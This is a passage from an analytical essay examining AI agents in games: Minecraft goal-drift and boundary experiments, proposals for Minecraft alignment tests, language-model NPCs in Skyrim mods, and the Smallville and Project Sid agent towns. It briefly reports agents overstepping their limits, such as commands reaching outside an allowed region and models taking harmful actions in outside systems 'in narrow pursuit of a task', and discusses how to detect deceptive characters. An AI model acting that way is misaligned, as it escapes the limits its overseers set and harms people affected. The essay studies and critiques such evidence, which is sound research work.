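The agent had no body in the game and acted by typing administrator commands, mainly `/fill`, which fills a box-shaped volume with one kind of block, up to 32,768 blocks at a time. The region ran from (−50, −64, −50) to (50, 256, 50), about 3.3 million blocks, so the job needed at least 100 `/fill` commands.

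The scaffold was a simple loop that sent the model the single word "Continue" after each set of commands. The objective stayed at the top of the model's input, followed by the last ten actions and their "Continue" messages. The scaffold dropped anything older to keep the input from growing too long.

In early runs, the agent tried many ways of adding diamonds, including creating chests full of them and attaching them to creatures. Some of its commands affected things outside the region because they used `@e`, which selects entities everywhere. The variety of commands also crashed the game. Andrzejewski says he then told the agent to use only `/fill`, but the final prompt as he prints it is looser. In it, he calls the agent "an all-powerful god", gives it the "sole purpose" of producing as many diamonds as possible within the region, and invites it to use its power "creatively". He limits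 the coordinates and the size of a `/fill` but otherwise asks for any valid Minecraft command.

With the revised prompt, the agent showed what Andrzejewski calls goal drift. It placed only diamond blocks for the first five to ten actions. At about action 14, it began to place diamond ore, and he saw this at roughly the same point in several trials. At action 22, it filled an area with gold ore. Over the next 20 actions, it moved on to building what looked like a castle of valuable materials, including gold, glass and end stone (a pale rock from another part of the game).

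He then added a separate model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to check the agent's actions from time to time. It had no memory of earlier checks and restated the goal when it found a deviation. The agent completed the task in all five attempts with the final set-up, compared with none of five with the early one. Andrzejewski reports that the method also worked with other main models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

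### Why diamonds turned into gold

Andrzejewski's explanation starts with the fact that a language model chooses each token, a word or piece of a word, partly at random. Sooner or later, it writes `diamond_ore` where it would normally write `diamond_block`. That slip becomes part of the model's recent history and makes the next slip more likely, and the deviations accumulate until the agent is doing something else.

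The ten-action memory is compatible with this. When gold ore appeared at action 22, the first slip, at action 14, was still in the model's input. By action 25 it had dropped out, but later deviations had taken its place. However, the same memory should also help the agent recover, because ten correct actions after a single slip would remove all trace of the error from the input. The drift therefore happens only if the model copies its deviations fairly reliably.

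The timing fits less well. If every action carried the same small chance of a slip, the first slip would come at very different points in different runs. If it came at action 14 on average, only about one run in seven would have its first slip between actions 12 and 16, and three runs in a row would all do so about once in 400 tries. A drift that begins at roughly the same action each time suggests a more systematic cause. One candidate is the memory window, which no longer includes the start of the run from about action 11. Another is that the agent could not tell how much of the region it had filled. It needed 100 or more commands, but its memory held only ten actions and it had no screenshots, which Andrzejewski lists as a future improvement. Changing the window to five or thirty actions would show whether the drift moves and help separate these possibilities, but he reports no such test.

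The wording of the prompt also matters, because it asks for "diamonds" and never for diamond blocks. A player who mines diamond ore gets a diamond, so filling the region with ore is a clumsy way of following the instruction to produce diamonds "in every way possible". The agent first broke the letter of the prompt at action 22, when it placed gold. The castle has some connection to the prompt's call for creativity, though glass and end stone contain no diamonds and the agent had clearly strayed from its goal by then. "Continue" doesn't help, because a model whose last few actions placed gold could just as well take it to mean more gold.

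The improvement from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5 is unlikely to be luck. If the two set-ups were equally good, five successes in ten runs would all fall in the later group only once in 252 times. But Andrzejewski reports the score of zero for his "initial simulations", so the later runs may also have benefited from changes to the prompt. His account of the checker is also inconsistent, since he writes both that it completely eliminated goal drift and that it struggled to recognise subtle drift. If it often missed the drift, the reminders may have caused the improvement, rather than the second model's judgement. Testing a script that repeated the goal every ten actions, without checking anything, would have shown how much the second model added.

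*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) later measured goal drift with more control. It defines drift as a tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline when the environment contains competing goals, or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to an end. The baseline matters because it shows what the agent does without the competing goals or the earlier goal. The Diamond Maximizer had no such comparison, and nothing in its world gave it a reason to pursue gold. Every agent tested in the 2025 study drifted more in settings that combined long, changing tasks with adversarial pressure.

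Their ablations give Andrzejewski's explanation some support. They tested agents over more than 100,000 tokens and found that, as the input grew longer, the agents became more prone to pattern-matching, in effect continuing whatever they had been doing. The Diamond Maximizer's input never held more than ten past actions, so length alone can't explain its drift, but a model that imitates its own recent actions would drift in both cases. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) builds on the same code and argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals. It cites Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business in which even capable models can fail catastrophically over very long runs. Together these results show that goal drift is a problem well beyond Minecraft, but they don't confirm that rare tokens caused it in this trial.

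### The tree house and the boundary

Stories like repligate's made some people think that Minecraft could be used to test alignment deliberately. Yonatan Cale argued for this in an online discussion in November 2024, giving the example of a player who asks an AI for wood and finds that it has chopped down the player's tree house. In Minecraft, unlike chess, an AI can play very well and still be terrible to play with, which makes it possible to measure alignment separately from ability.

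Cale proposed testing a training method that people hope will align AI, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. A model trained this way would play Minecraft with people, and researchers would see whether the world was still fun to play in. He would train it further on objective tasks, like filling a chest with gold or killing the game's dragon, but never on whether other players were enjoying themselves or whether a waterfall was pretty. Any respect for the tree house would therefore have to carry over from training outside the game. He asked readers who trusted a method whether a failure would change their minds, and those who distrusted it whether a success would.

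One objection is that models' training data includes a great deal about good and bad manners in Minecraft, so the game isn't really new to them. A commenter replied that this only limits what we can conclude from a success. If a model behaves badly in a game that its training data covers well, it will probably do worse somewhere unfamiliar. Another objection, that models can identify Minecraft as only a game, applies to much more than this proposal.

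Esben Kran of Apart Research pointed Cale to an existing Minecraft test in which the agent had to stay within a given area, as the Diamond Maximizer did. Cale didn't think such a test measured alignment, because a few lines in the scaffold could check each move and block any that left the area, leaving only awkward cases such as a river that sweeps the character away. He compared it to Pac-Man, where collecting points in a maze tests ability, and adding ghosts to avoid makes the game harder but doesn't make it a test of alignment. He wanted to know whether an AI understands the spirit of a request.

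Kran thought staying within bounds was one of the first problems to solve. He saw it as a toy version of much practical alignment work, which tries to stop models from producing things like drug recipes. He accepted that it was less relevant to kinds of alignment that companies have no commercial reason to work on. He also doubted that an AI's behaviour in Minecraft could show whether it understands the spirit of a request, and thought researchers would need to examine its reasoning or internal workings. Cale answered that anyone can check the result in the game, such as whether the tree house is still standing.

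The Diamond Maximizer supports each of them on a different point. Most of its boundary was the kind of rule Cale had in mind, since a script could reject any `/fill` with coordinates outside the region. But in early runs the agent broke the boundary by using `@e`, which contains no coordinates for the script to reject. Someone has to foresee that problem before they can write a rule against it, and unforeseen side effects are a large part of what worries people about more capable agents. Still, an agent that doesn't know how far a command reaches has made a mistake about Minecraft, which doesn't show that it would cross the boundary knowingly.

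The tree house better tests whether an agent follows the spirit of a request, because nobody states the rule, but Mindcraft could easily spoil the test. `!collectBlocks` gathers the nearest blocks of the requested type. If the nearest oak logs are in someone's wall, ordinary code will chop the wall, and the model may never learn that there was a house. In that case, the test measures the command's search rule. A commenter on Cale's proposal made the related point that Minecraft agents can act on far more than they can perceive, and that models would make fewer of these mistakes if they had to play through a human player's view. A fair version would tell the model that the nearby logs belong to a house, offer it a tree further away and count how often it chooses that tree.

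### Alignment MineTest and newer models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had planned a more systematic programme. *Alignment MineTest* describes its project built on Minetest, an open-source engine for games like Minecraft. The project focused mainly on corrigibility, meaning that an agent lets its operators correct it or shut it down. When the undated page was written, the project was in its early stages, and the team was still adding a standard training interface to the engine and training basic agents. The team planned to experiment next on goals that generalise wrongly, and eventually hoped to demonstrate failures of corrigibility and develop ways to prevent them. The page reports no results from those later stages.

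The agents in that plan were to learn by trial and error, without a language model. They would have read nothing about how to behave in Minecraft, which avoids the objection that the game is familiar. But they also wouldn't have learned what a house means to its owner, so if an agent chopped one down, we would learn little about whether a language model understands people.

The named models in repligate's account and in the Diamond Maximizer trial date from 2024 or earlier. Recent Minecraft studies mostly test other things. *MineNPC-Task* measures whether an agent completes its subtasks, and *Lies We Can See* gave some characters the role of killer. The office jobs that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues set for ten models in 2026 are closer to Kran's kind of test, because the instructions usually forbade the shortcut. The tree house also has a counterpart in more serious settings. When Anthropic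 reviewed incidents in 2026 in which its models got into real outside systems during security tests, it described a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

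## Language model characters in Skyrim mods

The Minecraft agents discussed so far had tasks but hardly any backstory, whereas language models in Skyrim mods play characters. Bethesda, Skyrim's developer, wrote lines and daily routines for the game's non-player characters (NPCs), such as innkeepers, guards and bandits. Mods like Mantella let a language model write new lines for them and sometimes choose their actions. If an NPC threatens the player, the model may only be playing the character as its biography suggests.

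### From a spoken question to a drawn sword

The player starts a Mantella conversation by casting a spell on a character or pressing a key. The prompt contains the player's transcribed words, the character's background, recent events and memories of earlier conversations. PC Gamer's *Modder wires ChatGPT into Skyrim VR so NPCs can roleplay* reports that in an early version, the developer had ChatGPT summarise each conversation when it ended, for use in later prompts.

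In the version for Bethesda's *Fallout 4*, the list of events includes the time, the location, items the player picks up and damage the player takes, according to its publisher, YetAnotherModder. Players can also type in events of their own, such as "Piper heard a gunshot" (Piper is a character in that game), and the scaffold sends these to the model along with the real ones. A character that panics in a video may therefore be reacting to something the player made up.

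Speech recognition adds its own errors. Art from the Machine, Mantella's developer, says version 0.13 mistakes background noise for speech less often. Developers of a rival mod, CHIM, have had to reduce how often the phrase "Thanks for Watching!" turned up, apparently transcribed when nobody had said it.

CHIM grew out of Herika, a mod that added a single companion, also named Herika. Dwemer Dynamics' *Herika* describes a plugin that collects events from the game and a server that passes them to the model. If the player kills a draugr (an undead warrior), the plugin reports the death, the server combines it with recent dialogue and the location, and the model writes a comment for Herika to speak. CHIM can do this for any NPC. Each NPC has its own settings, so two characters in the same tavern can run on different models.

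The model that writes the dialogue isn't always the only one involved in an action. In Herika, a separate AI layer called the Narrator interpreted the player's request and triggered the command. The *Skyrim AI Follower Framework Manual*, written for Herika's successor, describes a small helper model that reads everything the player says, decides whether it calls for an action and, if so, adds a recommendation to the main model's prompt. SkyrimNet, a newer mod, has a "gamemaster" that manages the whole scene. According to SkyrimNet's *action repository*, it will often make characters drink a health potion when they need one, which could look like self-preservation even though the gamemaster makes the decision.

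Newer versions give the models more information and more ways to act. PC Gamer's *This Skyrim mod that makes NPCs AI chatterboxes* reports that Mantella 0.14 adds nearby characters, combat targets and their deaths to the prompt, along with the game's original dialogue. Mantella also supports more complex actions. SkyrimNet's *Custom Action System* can make any function written in Papyrus, Skyrim's scripting language, available to the model as an action.

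Characters can also start talking without being prompted by the player. In Mantella, NPCs can begin conversations with each other, and up to five can talk in a group. Since version 0.14, an NPC can also walk up to the player and speak first, though this is off by default. In CHIM, when one character answers the player, another may join in. Dwemer Dynamics' changelog for CHIM, which runs to spring 2025, also mentions "bored events", apparently prompts to speak when little is happening. One update made them more frequent, and a later one fixed a fault that triggered them far too often. Players may therefore mistake a companion's constant talking for loneliness when a timer is causing it.

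### A bandit who threatens, then attacks

Suppose a player starts a Mantella conversation with a bandit, who demands gold and attacks after the player refuses. Several parts of the system could have produced the attack, even though it looks like a decision to use violence after a threat failed.

A character's biography may contain very little. Mantella keeps a table of named characters with written backgrounds. Its *Adding Modded NPCs* page explains that, for characters missing from the table, Mantella infers a background from the name. A generic bandit's biography might therefore be little more than what the word "bandit" suggests. Mantella also stores no memories for such characters by default, so a bandit's apparent lack of a grudge the next day is not evidence of forgiveness.

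The model contributes the most in the conversation. It writes the bandit's threat, and it may have the bandit haggle, back down or tell the player a sad story. If the player refuses, the model's reply may call for an attack, but even this choice depends on the action list and its instructions. YetAnotherModder says that characters "may attack you if you offend them", and UploadVR's *Playing Skyrim VR With ChatGPT Powering NPC Conversations* says that the player can turn hostility on. An add-on by giamel, in *Mantella File Depot*, has the model begin its reply with a keyword for each action. Its instructions for a character angered by the player are to pick a tavern at random and go there, so the same bandit might leave instead of attacking.

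Skyrim's engine takes over once the fight starts, selecting the bandit's weapon, moving the bandit towards the player and timing the blows. Other bandits usually join in because they belong to the same faction, a group whose members share allies and enemies. Outside combat, according to the CreationKit Wiki's *AI Packages Tab*, a character works down a list of behaviours and runs the first one whose conditions hold.

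The engine could also have started the fight. The editor for an earlier Fallout game, which runs on a related engine, has a setting that makes a character warn anyone neutral or hostile who comes within a given distance. UESP's *AI Data Tab* explains that the character attacks if the intruder stays too long, or immediately if the intruder comes within half that distance. Skyrim has a similar rule, and a player who stands in front of a bandit to negotiate triggers it, so the refusal may have had nothing to do with the attack. Casting the spell that opens the conversation can also turn certain NPCs hostile, and Mantella's *Installation* recommends another mod to prevent this.

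A friendlier bandit could be more misleading. Suppose the model writes, "Fair enough, you may pass", and the engine's rule then makes the bandit attack. This looks to the player like a lie followed by an ambush. But if the model's text never called for an attack, nothing in the system planned one while promising safe passage, because the model wrote the dialogue and the engine started the attack.

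Anyone who has the mod installed could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time and repeating the scene:

| Change | What it would mean if the bandit still attacked |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the model | The engine's rules are enough to produce the attack |
| Remove the attack action but keep the model | The model didn't start the fight through the action list |
| Put the bandit in a faction friendly to the player | Ordinary faction hostility isn't needed |
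| Replace the biography with an innkeeper's | The bandit's written character isn't needed |
| Use a different model | The attack isn't peculiar to one model |

The faction test needs only a short script, because the CreationKit Wiki's *Actor Script* lists a function that adds a character to a faction. Each version would need many runs.

### Studies of players

Researchers have mostly studied how people experience these characters. In *LLM-Powered NPCs*, Trukhin, Isaksson and Eladhari (2026) interviewed and observed people playing with Mantella. The conversations seemed more natural than those with scripted NPCs, and players had a greater sense of agency and more reason to play again. Slow replies and lapses in coherence made the experience worse. The chapter also reports that unique personalities emerged, but Mantella already gives its named characters different backgrounds, so distinct personalities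 are the expected result of the prompts. To show that the model added to these differences, researchers would need to give several characters the same biography, or none.

For the master's thesis *A Modular Framework for LLM-Driven NPCs in Skyrim*, Irfan Pasha (2026) had nine people try both a scripted character and one controlled by a language model, then interviewed them. They found the language model character more interactive, companion-like and immersive, mainly because they felt noticed and accompanied. The thesis describes a scaffold with five modules, including one for memory, but the memory module wasn't connected during play. Participants felt accompanied by a character with no working long-term memory, so a player's impression may reveal little about the system behind a character.

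Larger studies have used other games. *Quest of Aivengarde* compared scripted dialogue with three designs in which a language model rephrased written lines, mixed its own lines with written ones, or wrote all the dialogue. Among 64 participants, dialogue written entirely by the model led to longer and more natural conversations, and casual players found it particularly engaging. *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters’ Perceived Realism and Performance* (2025) had 18 people question a suspect controlled by GPT-4 Turbo in virtual reality and decide whether he or she was guilty. The study evaluated realism, usability and the system's performance. It did not examine lying, although the same set-up could have been used to do so.

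None of these studies measures deception, resource seeking or cooperation as a tendency of the model. *Collaborative Quest Completion with LLM-driven Non-Player Characters in Minecraft* (2024) comes closest to measuring cooperation. In it, 28 gamers each played for half an hour with two characters. The quest required the player and the characters to work together, so a character that helped was doing what it was designed to do.

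Questionnaires would be a poor way to detect deception. The trust items in *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (2026) ask whether NPCs usually understand the player, give useful responses and speak reliably enough. A character that lied well could score highly on all of them. *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025) cites earlier work in which players quickly spotted contradictions, but a false statement that contradicts nothing the player knows is much harder to catch. *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026) recorded full transcripts because participants who didn't know the written story couldn't report when the model invented a detail. A study of deception would need the same kind of log, as well as a record of what the character had been told.

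### A character told to be a thief

Herika's page shows how much a one-line character description can change her answers. Its developers asked her what she thought of Talos, a god in the game, under four different descriptions. The default Herika likes jokes and sarcasm, while another is rude and dismissive. A third speaks only in rhymes and thinks Talos is a mudcrab, a kind of giant crab. That answer doesn't show that the model holds mistaken beliefs about Talos, because Herika is, as the developers' notes say, "an AI interpreting a character from Skyrim".

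Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), apply this idea to all conversation with language models. They argue that a model is best understood as role-playing "all the way down", with no true voice underneath. When it answers questions helpfully, it is playing a helpful assistant. If its training text is out of date, it may say that France are the football world champions, but it doesn't literally believe this and is only playing a character who would. It can "deliberately" say something false only in the sense that it is playing a deceptive character.

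On this account, if a Skyrim character told to be a thief picks the player's pocket and lies about it, this shows only that the model can play a thief. The theft is seeded behaviour, and so is the lie unless it goes well beyond what the part requires. Playing an assigned part, whether a thief or a scrupulous priest, is not evidence of the model's own honesty or dishonesty. The same caution applies to behaviour that follows from the biographies given to Smallville's residents, and to the killers in Ahn and colleagues' murder game, whose role came from the rules. It would be more informative if a character told to be an honest merchant began stealing from customers without any encouragement in the prompt or the action list.

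Players can also shape a character's personality without meaning to. CHIM can update a character's profile from recent conversations, and the manual suggests using this to create a personality by telling the character things about itself, such as that it is a famous champion who loves parties. If a player keeps joking that a companion is a thief, the companion may start acting like one. Herika's players could set goals such as making "loads of money", and her interest in gold would then be very weak evidence about the underlying model.

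### What breaks the part

Explaining the behaviour as role-play doesn't make it harmless. A model playing a thief could steal real money if it had access to a bank account. The explanation also leaves open which roles a model will accept and how well it will sustain them, both of which can differ between models given the same prompt.

*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) measured how faithfully language models play characters at four moral levels, from paragons to villains. The portrayals became steadily less faithful as the characters became less moral. General chatbot ability was a poor predictor of skill at playing villains, and models with strong safety training did particularly badly. Training seems to have left these models with a tendency to behave well that persists even when they are told to be wicked. Even if villains are harder to write, that wouldn't easily explain why the most safety-trained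 models had the most trouble. Safety training might therefore be why a bandit in Skyrim acts gently when its biography describes a brute.

Training can also keep a model in character. *tamriel-actor-7b*, by VoxelSparrow, describes a small model trained further on Elder Scrolls texts and Mantella's own prompt format for this purpose. When the model is asked about its favourite phone while playing Lydia, one of the player's companions, Lydia wonders whether a phone is a trinket from a ruin. This response is evidence of what the model was trained to do, and a general-purpose model might break character at the same question.

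Shanahan and colleagues also suggest a way to detect a deceptive character. To deceive well, it must answer differently depending on what the listener knows, so asking the same question in different contexts can expose it. An experimenter could have the owner of a stolen purse and a fellow thief each ask a Skyrim character where the purse is. If the character lied only to the owner, it would be keeping track of who knew what. Running this test on several models would show how well each plays a deceiver, and repeating it with a character described as honest would show whether any of them deceive when the role doesn't call for it.

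Such a test would have to separate reluctance to play the part from technical failure. *Conversational Non Player Characters*, a thesis based on 540 conversations with three models playing three NPCs, sorts conversation failures into eight types. The models were good at role-play but had difficulty following instructions about output format. In a mod that needs an exact keyword at the start of a reply, a bandit could threaten to kill the player and then stand still because the model put the keyword in the wrong place. Someone watching could easily mistake this for mercy, so a researcher would have to count formatting errors separately from replies that did not try to trigger an attack.

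## Towns of generative agents: Smallville and Project Sid

The 25 residents of Smallville, a simulated village, mostly talk to each other, whereas most conversations in a Skyrim mod involve the player. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues ran the village for two days of game time and tracked how news of a Valentine's Day party spread. The start-up Altera later put hundreds of agents into Minecraft. Its report, *Project Sid* (2024), describes agents that took up jobs, voted on taxes and passed on a religion. Both projects are known for unscripted behaviour, so interpreting their results requires knowing what the experimenters wrote beforehand.

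### How Smallville's residents remember and plan

Each resident starts as one paragraph of text, which the scaffold splits into separate memories. The paragraph for John Lin, a pharmacist, mentions that he loves his family and that he and his colleague Tom Moreno like to discuss local politics. The model, GPT-3.5, writes a sentence about what a resident is doing, such as making espresso, and ordinary code moves the resident's character to the right place on the map.

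The scaffold records what each resident does and notices in a memory stream, a list of sentences that also stores when each memory was new and when the scaffold last retrieved it. The list soon becomes too long for a prompt, so the scaffold scores every memory and includes only the highest-ranked ones:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights (the α's) to 1. Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the memory was last retrieved. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives each new memory, for example 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking a crush out. Relevance measures how similar the memory's embedding is to that of the current situation. The scaffold then rescales each score so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest 1.

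Suppose someone asks Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, about Valentine's Day, and she has only three memories. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this (each arrow leads from the raw value to the rescaled one):

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussing a party with Maria | 24 | 0.887 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 0.80 → 1 | 2.00 |
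| Setting out the pastries | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 1.17 |
| Seeing that the fridge is empty | 10 | 0.951 → 0.59 | 3 → 0.25 | 0.20 → 0 | 0.84 |

The memory of the party ranks first although it is the oldest. Retrieving it also resets its recency score, which makes it easier to retrieve next time. Any topic that the model rates as important and that has already come up once therefore has an advantage in later conversations. Some of the agents' interest in parties and elections may come from this scoring method.

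Residents also form more general thoughts, called reflections. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a day, the scaffold shows the model the latest 100 memories and asks what questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question, asks the model for general insights and stores those in the memory stream too. For example, a user asked the student Klaus Mueller whom he would like to spend an hour with. With only raw observations, he chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. With reflections, he chose Maria Lopez, who shares his interest in research.

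The model plans a resident's day by outlining it in five to eight parts, then dividing those into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because lunch is plausible at each of those times. When a resident notices something, the scaffold prompts the model to decide whether the resident should react and, if so, to rewrite the rest of the plan.

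### How believable the residents were

Park and colleagues tested this architecture by interviewing the residents at the end of the two days, asking questions such as what they would do if their breakfast were burning. A hundred people each watched a replay of one resident's life and ranked five sets of answers by how believable they were. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating video game players.

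| Who or what answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers writing as the resident | 22.95 |
| Without any of the memory stream | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. The researchers included ordinary online crowdworkers as a check on basic competence, not as a measure of the best that people can do. The paper gives the gap between the top and bottom versions as eight standard deviations. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the standard deviation here is the uncertainty in a rating, which shrinks as more people vote, rather than the spread between individual answers.

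The reduced versions answered questions from memories that the full architecture had built up in the village. They weren't run in the village themselves, because separate simulations would have diverged and been hard to compare. The ablation therefore shows that memory, plans and reflections make a resident's answers more believable, but it can't show whether the party would have happened without them.

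### The party and the mayoral candidate

At the start, only Isabella knew about the party and only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor. Two days later, Park and colleagues asked all 25 residents about both. Thirteen (52%) knew about the party and eight (32%) knew about Sam's candidacy. The researchers found the conversations in which these residents had heard the news, so none of the answers were made up. Of the 300 possible pairs of residents, the share who knew of each other rose from 0.167 (about 50 pairs) to 0.74 (about 222).

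Isabella invited friends and customers to the party and decorated the café with Maria's help. Maria asked Klaus to come with her. Of the 12 residents who had heard about the party from others, five came. Three of the seven who stayed away said they had other commitments, and the other four said they were interested but hadn't planned to go.

The researchers gave Isabella the wish to hold a party at the café from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February. The paper's abstract describes this as the only seed, but its main text also mentions Maria's crush on Klaus, which was in her starting description. The researchers also partly seeded the election by including John's political chats with Tom in his starting memories. They did not script the guest list, the decorating, Maria's invitation or who would turn up.

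A simple script that had everyone who heard about the party tell everyone they met could also have spread the news, and it would probably have reached more than 13 residents, given how many got to know each other. The language model made the spread patchier and gave people reasons to stay away. Memory failures also contributed. Rajiv Patel had heard about Sam's candidacy but told the interviewer that he hadn't been following the election closely. The four residents who expressed interest in the party but didn't come more likely stayed away because the invitation wasn't among the memories in the prompt when the model planned their day than because they were insincere.

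Some odd behaviour was plainly an artifact. Several residents began having lunch at the bar once they learned it existed, and Park and colleagues treated this as an error in choosing locations.

"Generative Agents" also describes the residents as too agreeable and suggests that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, may be the cause. Other residents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party. Neither suited her character, but she rarely said no, and she later told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. None of this was in her description, so it is better evidence of a tendency in the model than the party is. Some of the village's cooperation may also come from the model's tendency to agree.

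Later summaries can differ from the original paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that some of the agents showed deception or stubbornness. Park and colleagues measured how news spread, how many agents came to know each other, and how many attended the party. They did not measure deception, and they complained that the agents were too cooperative, which is close to the opposite of stubbornness.

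### Project Sid's agents

Altera built its agents on an architecture called PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration). PIANO runs about ten modules at the same time and at different speeds, whereas Smallville's scaffold goes through its steps in order. The modules read from and write to a shared record of the agent's state. They handle memory, speech, goals and movement, keep track of other agents, and check whether actions had the expected result.

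Parallel modules can contradict each other. In an example from *Project Sid*, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Her speech module produces "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her exploring, and Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. Abby's reply is a mistake, not a deception, as when a Mindcraft character says "On my way!" and stays put. PIANO reduces the problem with a cognitive controller, a module that receives a filtered summary of the agent's state and makes the main decisions. The controller sends each decision to the other modules, including the speech module, whose output depends heavily on it.

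The designers can also use the filter to shape an agent's character, for example making it very sociable by always letting social information through to the controller. When the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell asked about this in the interview *'Digital humans' in a virtual world* (Mitchell, 2025), Altera's chief executive, Robert Yang, said, "We essentially prompt them to be pro-social." He also described a boredom counter, similar to the "bored events" in the Skyrim mod CHIM. It rises until something interesting happens, and if it reaches a threshold, the controller receives the message "You feel bored."

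### Thirty villagers find jobs

In the jobs experiment, Altera put 30 agents in a village for 20 minutes. They all had the same two traits, independence and a habit of saying what they were doing. They also had the same memories of where to find farmland, ore, animals and trees, and the same goal of surviving together and creating an efficient community. Every five to ten seconds, each agent could choose a new subgoal after seeing a summary of what the others were doing.

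The agents became farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most kept their roles. Their actions matched their roles, with farmers gathering seeds and guards making fences. When Altera removed the social awareness module, so that agents couldn't build profiles of each other, their roles became similar and kept changing. The results combine three simulations with the module and three without. In two further versions, Altera changed only the shared goal. A military village produced scouts and strategists, and an artistic one produced curators and collectors.

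This is the strongest evidence in *Project Sid* for a pattern that nobody scripted. The agents began with the same instructions but ended up with different jobs, and the difference depended on their knowing about each other. However, the prompt encouraged lasting roles, because it instructed each agent to "keep the same subgoal" unless it had none or had already achieved it. If the agents without the social module also received that instruction, it can't be the whole explanation, since their roles didn't last. A script that chose whichever useful job had the fewest workers would also produce a division of labour.

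GPT-4o assigned the job titles after the run, based on each agent's recent subgoals. It labelled one agent an engineer because the subgoals were about advanced farming techniques. Altera acknowledges that "farmer" would also have been correct, so the variety of roles depends partly on GPT-4o's labelling.

### A vote on taxes

The tax experiment had 25 ordinary citizens, three influencers and an election manager, which was also an agent. Altera gave them a constitution that set a 20% tax. Every two minutes, the citizens received a signal to put part of their inventory into a community chest. They could comment on the constitution, and the election manager turned their comments into amendments. After a vote, the manager rewrote the law halfway through the 20-minute run.

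In some runs, all three influencers opposed the tax. One had the instruction "You think 20% is incredibly high and that it should be around 5-10%". In other runs, they wanted a higher tax, and one prompt specified at least 25%. The citizens had occupations such as builder, and some of their prompts described whom they could buy materials from.

Before the vote, the citizens paid about 20% whichever side the influencers were on. In one run with influencers who opposed the tax, the new law set a rate of 5 to 10%, the same range as in the influencer's prompt, and payments fell to 9%. With influencers who favoured the tax, payments rose. Altera ran each version four times.

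When Altera kept the constitution fixed, payments stayed the same despite the influencers' campaigning, so the citizens were responding to the law. Payments rose after the vote in both the pro-tax and anti-tax runs when Altera removed the social, goal and grounding modules. However, Altera doesn't describe a version without influencers, so we don't know what the citizens would have chosen.

The citizens paid the tax even though there were no police. The model had a text labelled as a constitution and a signal that it was time to pay, which could explain the payments without civic virtue. Yang similarly told Mitchell that the model supplies the common-sense idea that people should follow laws. The experiment shows that these agents obey written rules and that persuasion can change how they vote, but Altera supplied the tax, the voting system and the campaigners.

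### Twenty priests among 500 agents

For the religion experiment, Altera spread 500 agents across six towns and the countryside between them. Twenty of the agents, all starting in the town of Meadowbrook, were priests of Pastafarianism, a real-world parody religion whose god is the Flying Spaghetti Monster. A sample prompt describes a passionate believer who wants to convert others and has a talent for linking their interests to the faith. It includes the line "You cannot help but continue to invite others". The other agents had randomly generated personalities.

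*Project Sid* counts an agent as a direct convert if it says "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it says only "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups were still growing after two hours. Pastafarianism also spread to other towns as priests and converts travelled.

By this measure, an agent that says "I don't want to be a Pastafarian" is a direct convert. Agents can move up from indirect to direct convert but never down, so the combined number of converts can't fall even if everyone loses interest. The count measures how far the priests' vocabulary spread, which is useful to know but far from a measure of belief. The experiment had only one run and no comparison condition. A run without priests would have shown how often agents mention pasta anyway, and a run with 20 enthusiasts for an ordinary topic, such as fence repair, would have shown whether the religion's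 content mattered.

Altera also tracked themes in the agents' goals, which it called cultural memes. No agents were assigned to promote them. Environmental projects were popular in the town of Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater, while agents in the countryside produced fewer memes per head. The towns may have developed different fashions through conversation, but each had only 33 agents with random personalities, so a few keen gardeners could have started Woodhaven's. Altera's list of memes also includes "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", which it describes as an error pattern.

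### Bribes, money and the press

Some press reports gave the agents more credit than Altera's own paper does. Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft* says that each agent had total autonomy. TechRadar's headline, *AI characters find religion in Minecraft*, leaves out that 20 of them were religious from the start. Altera simulated more than 1,000 agents, but they overloaded the server and sometimes stopped responding, so the published results on culture and religion come from the run with 500.

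Future Commerce's *The Miner, The Merchant, and The Priest* (2024) says the agents "invent currency". Another story says the priests used gems to bribe people into joining them. *Project Sid* contains no experiment on currency and no evidence of bribery. Altera's *What is Project Sid?* lists trading and the economy among the things the company investigated and mentions trade activity as a benchmark, but gives no figures. Yang told Mitchell there was no established way to measure whether agents had a functioning economy.

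Bribery and an invented currency may have appeared in runs that the paper doesn't cover. Agents in the religion experiment started with valuable items, and the sample priest had 16 diamonds, so they could have given gifts. To show bribery, Altera would need a log of gifts, conversations that tied them to conversion, and a comparison with how much other agents gave away. Bribery would be more revealing than preaching, because the sample prompt tells priests to recruit people but doesn't mention paying them. To invent a currency, agents would have to start accepting an item they had no use for because they expected others to accept it too.

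### When a custom is the agents' own

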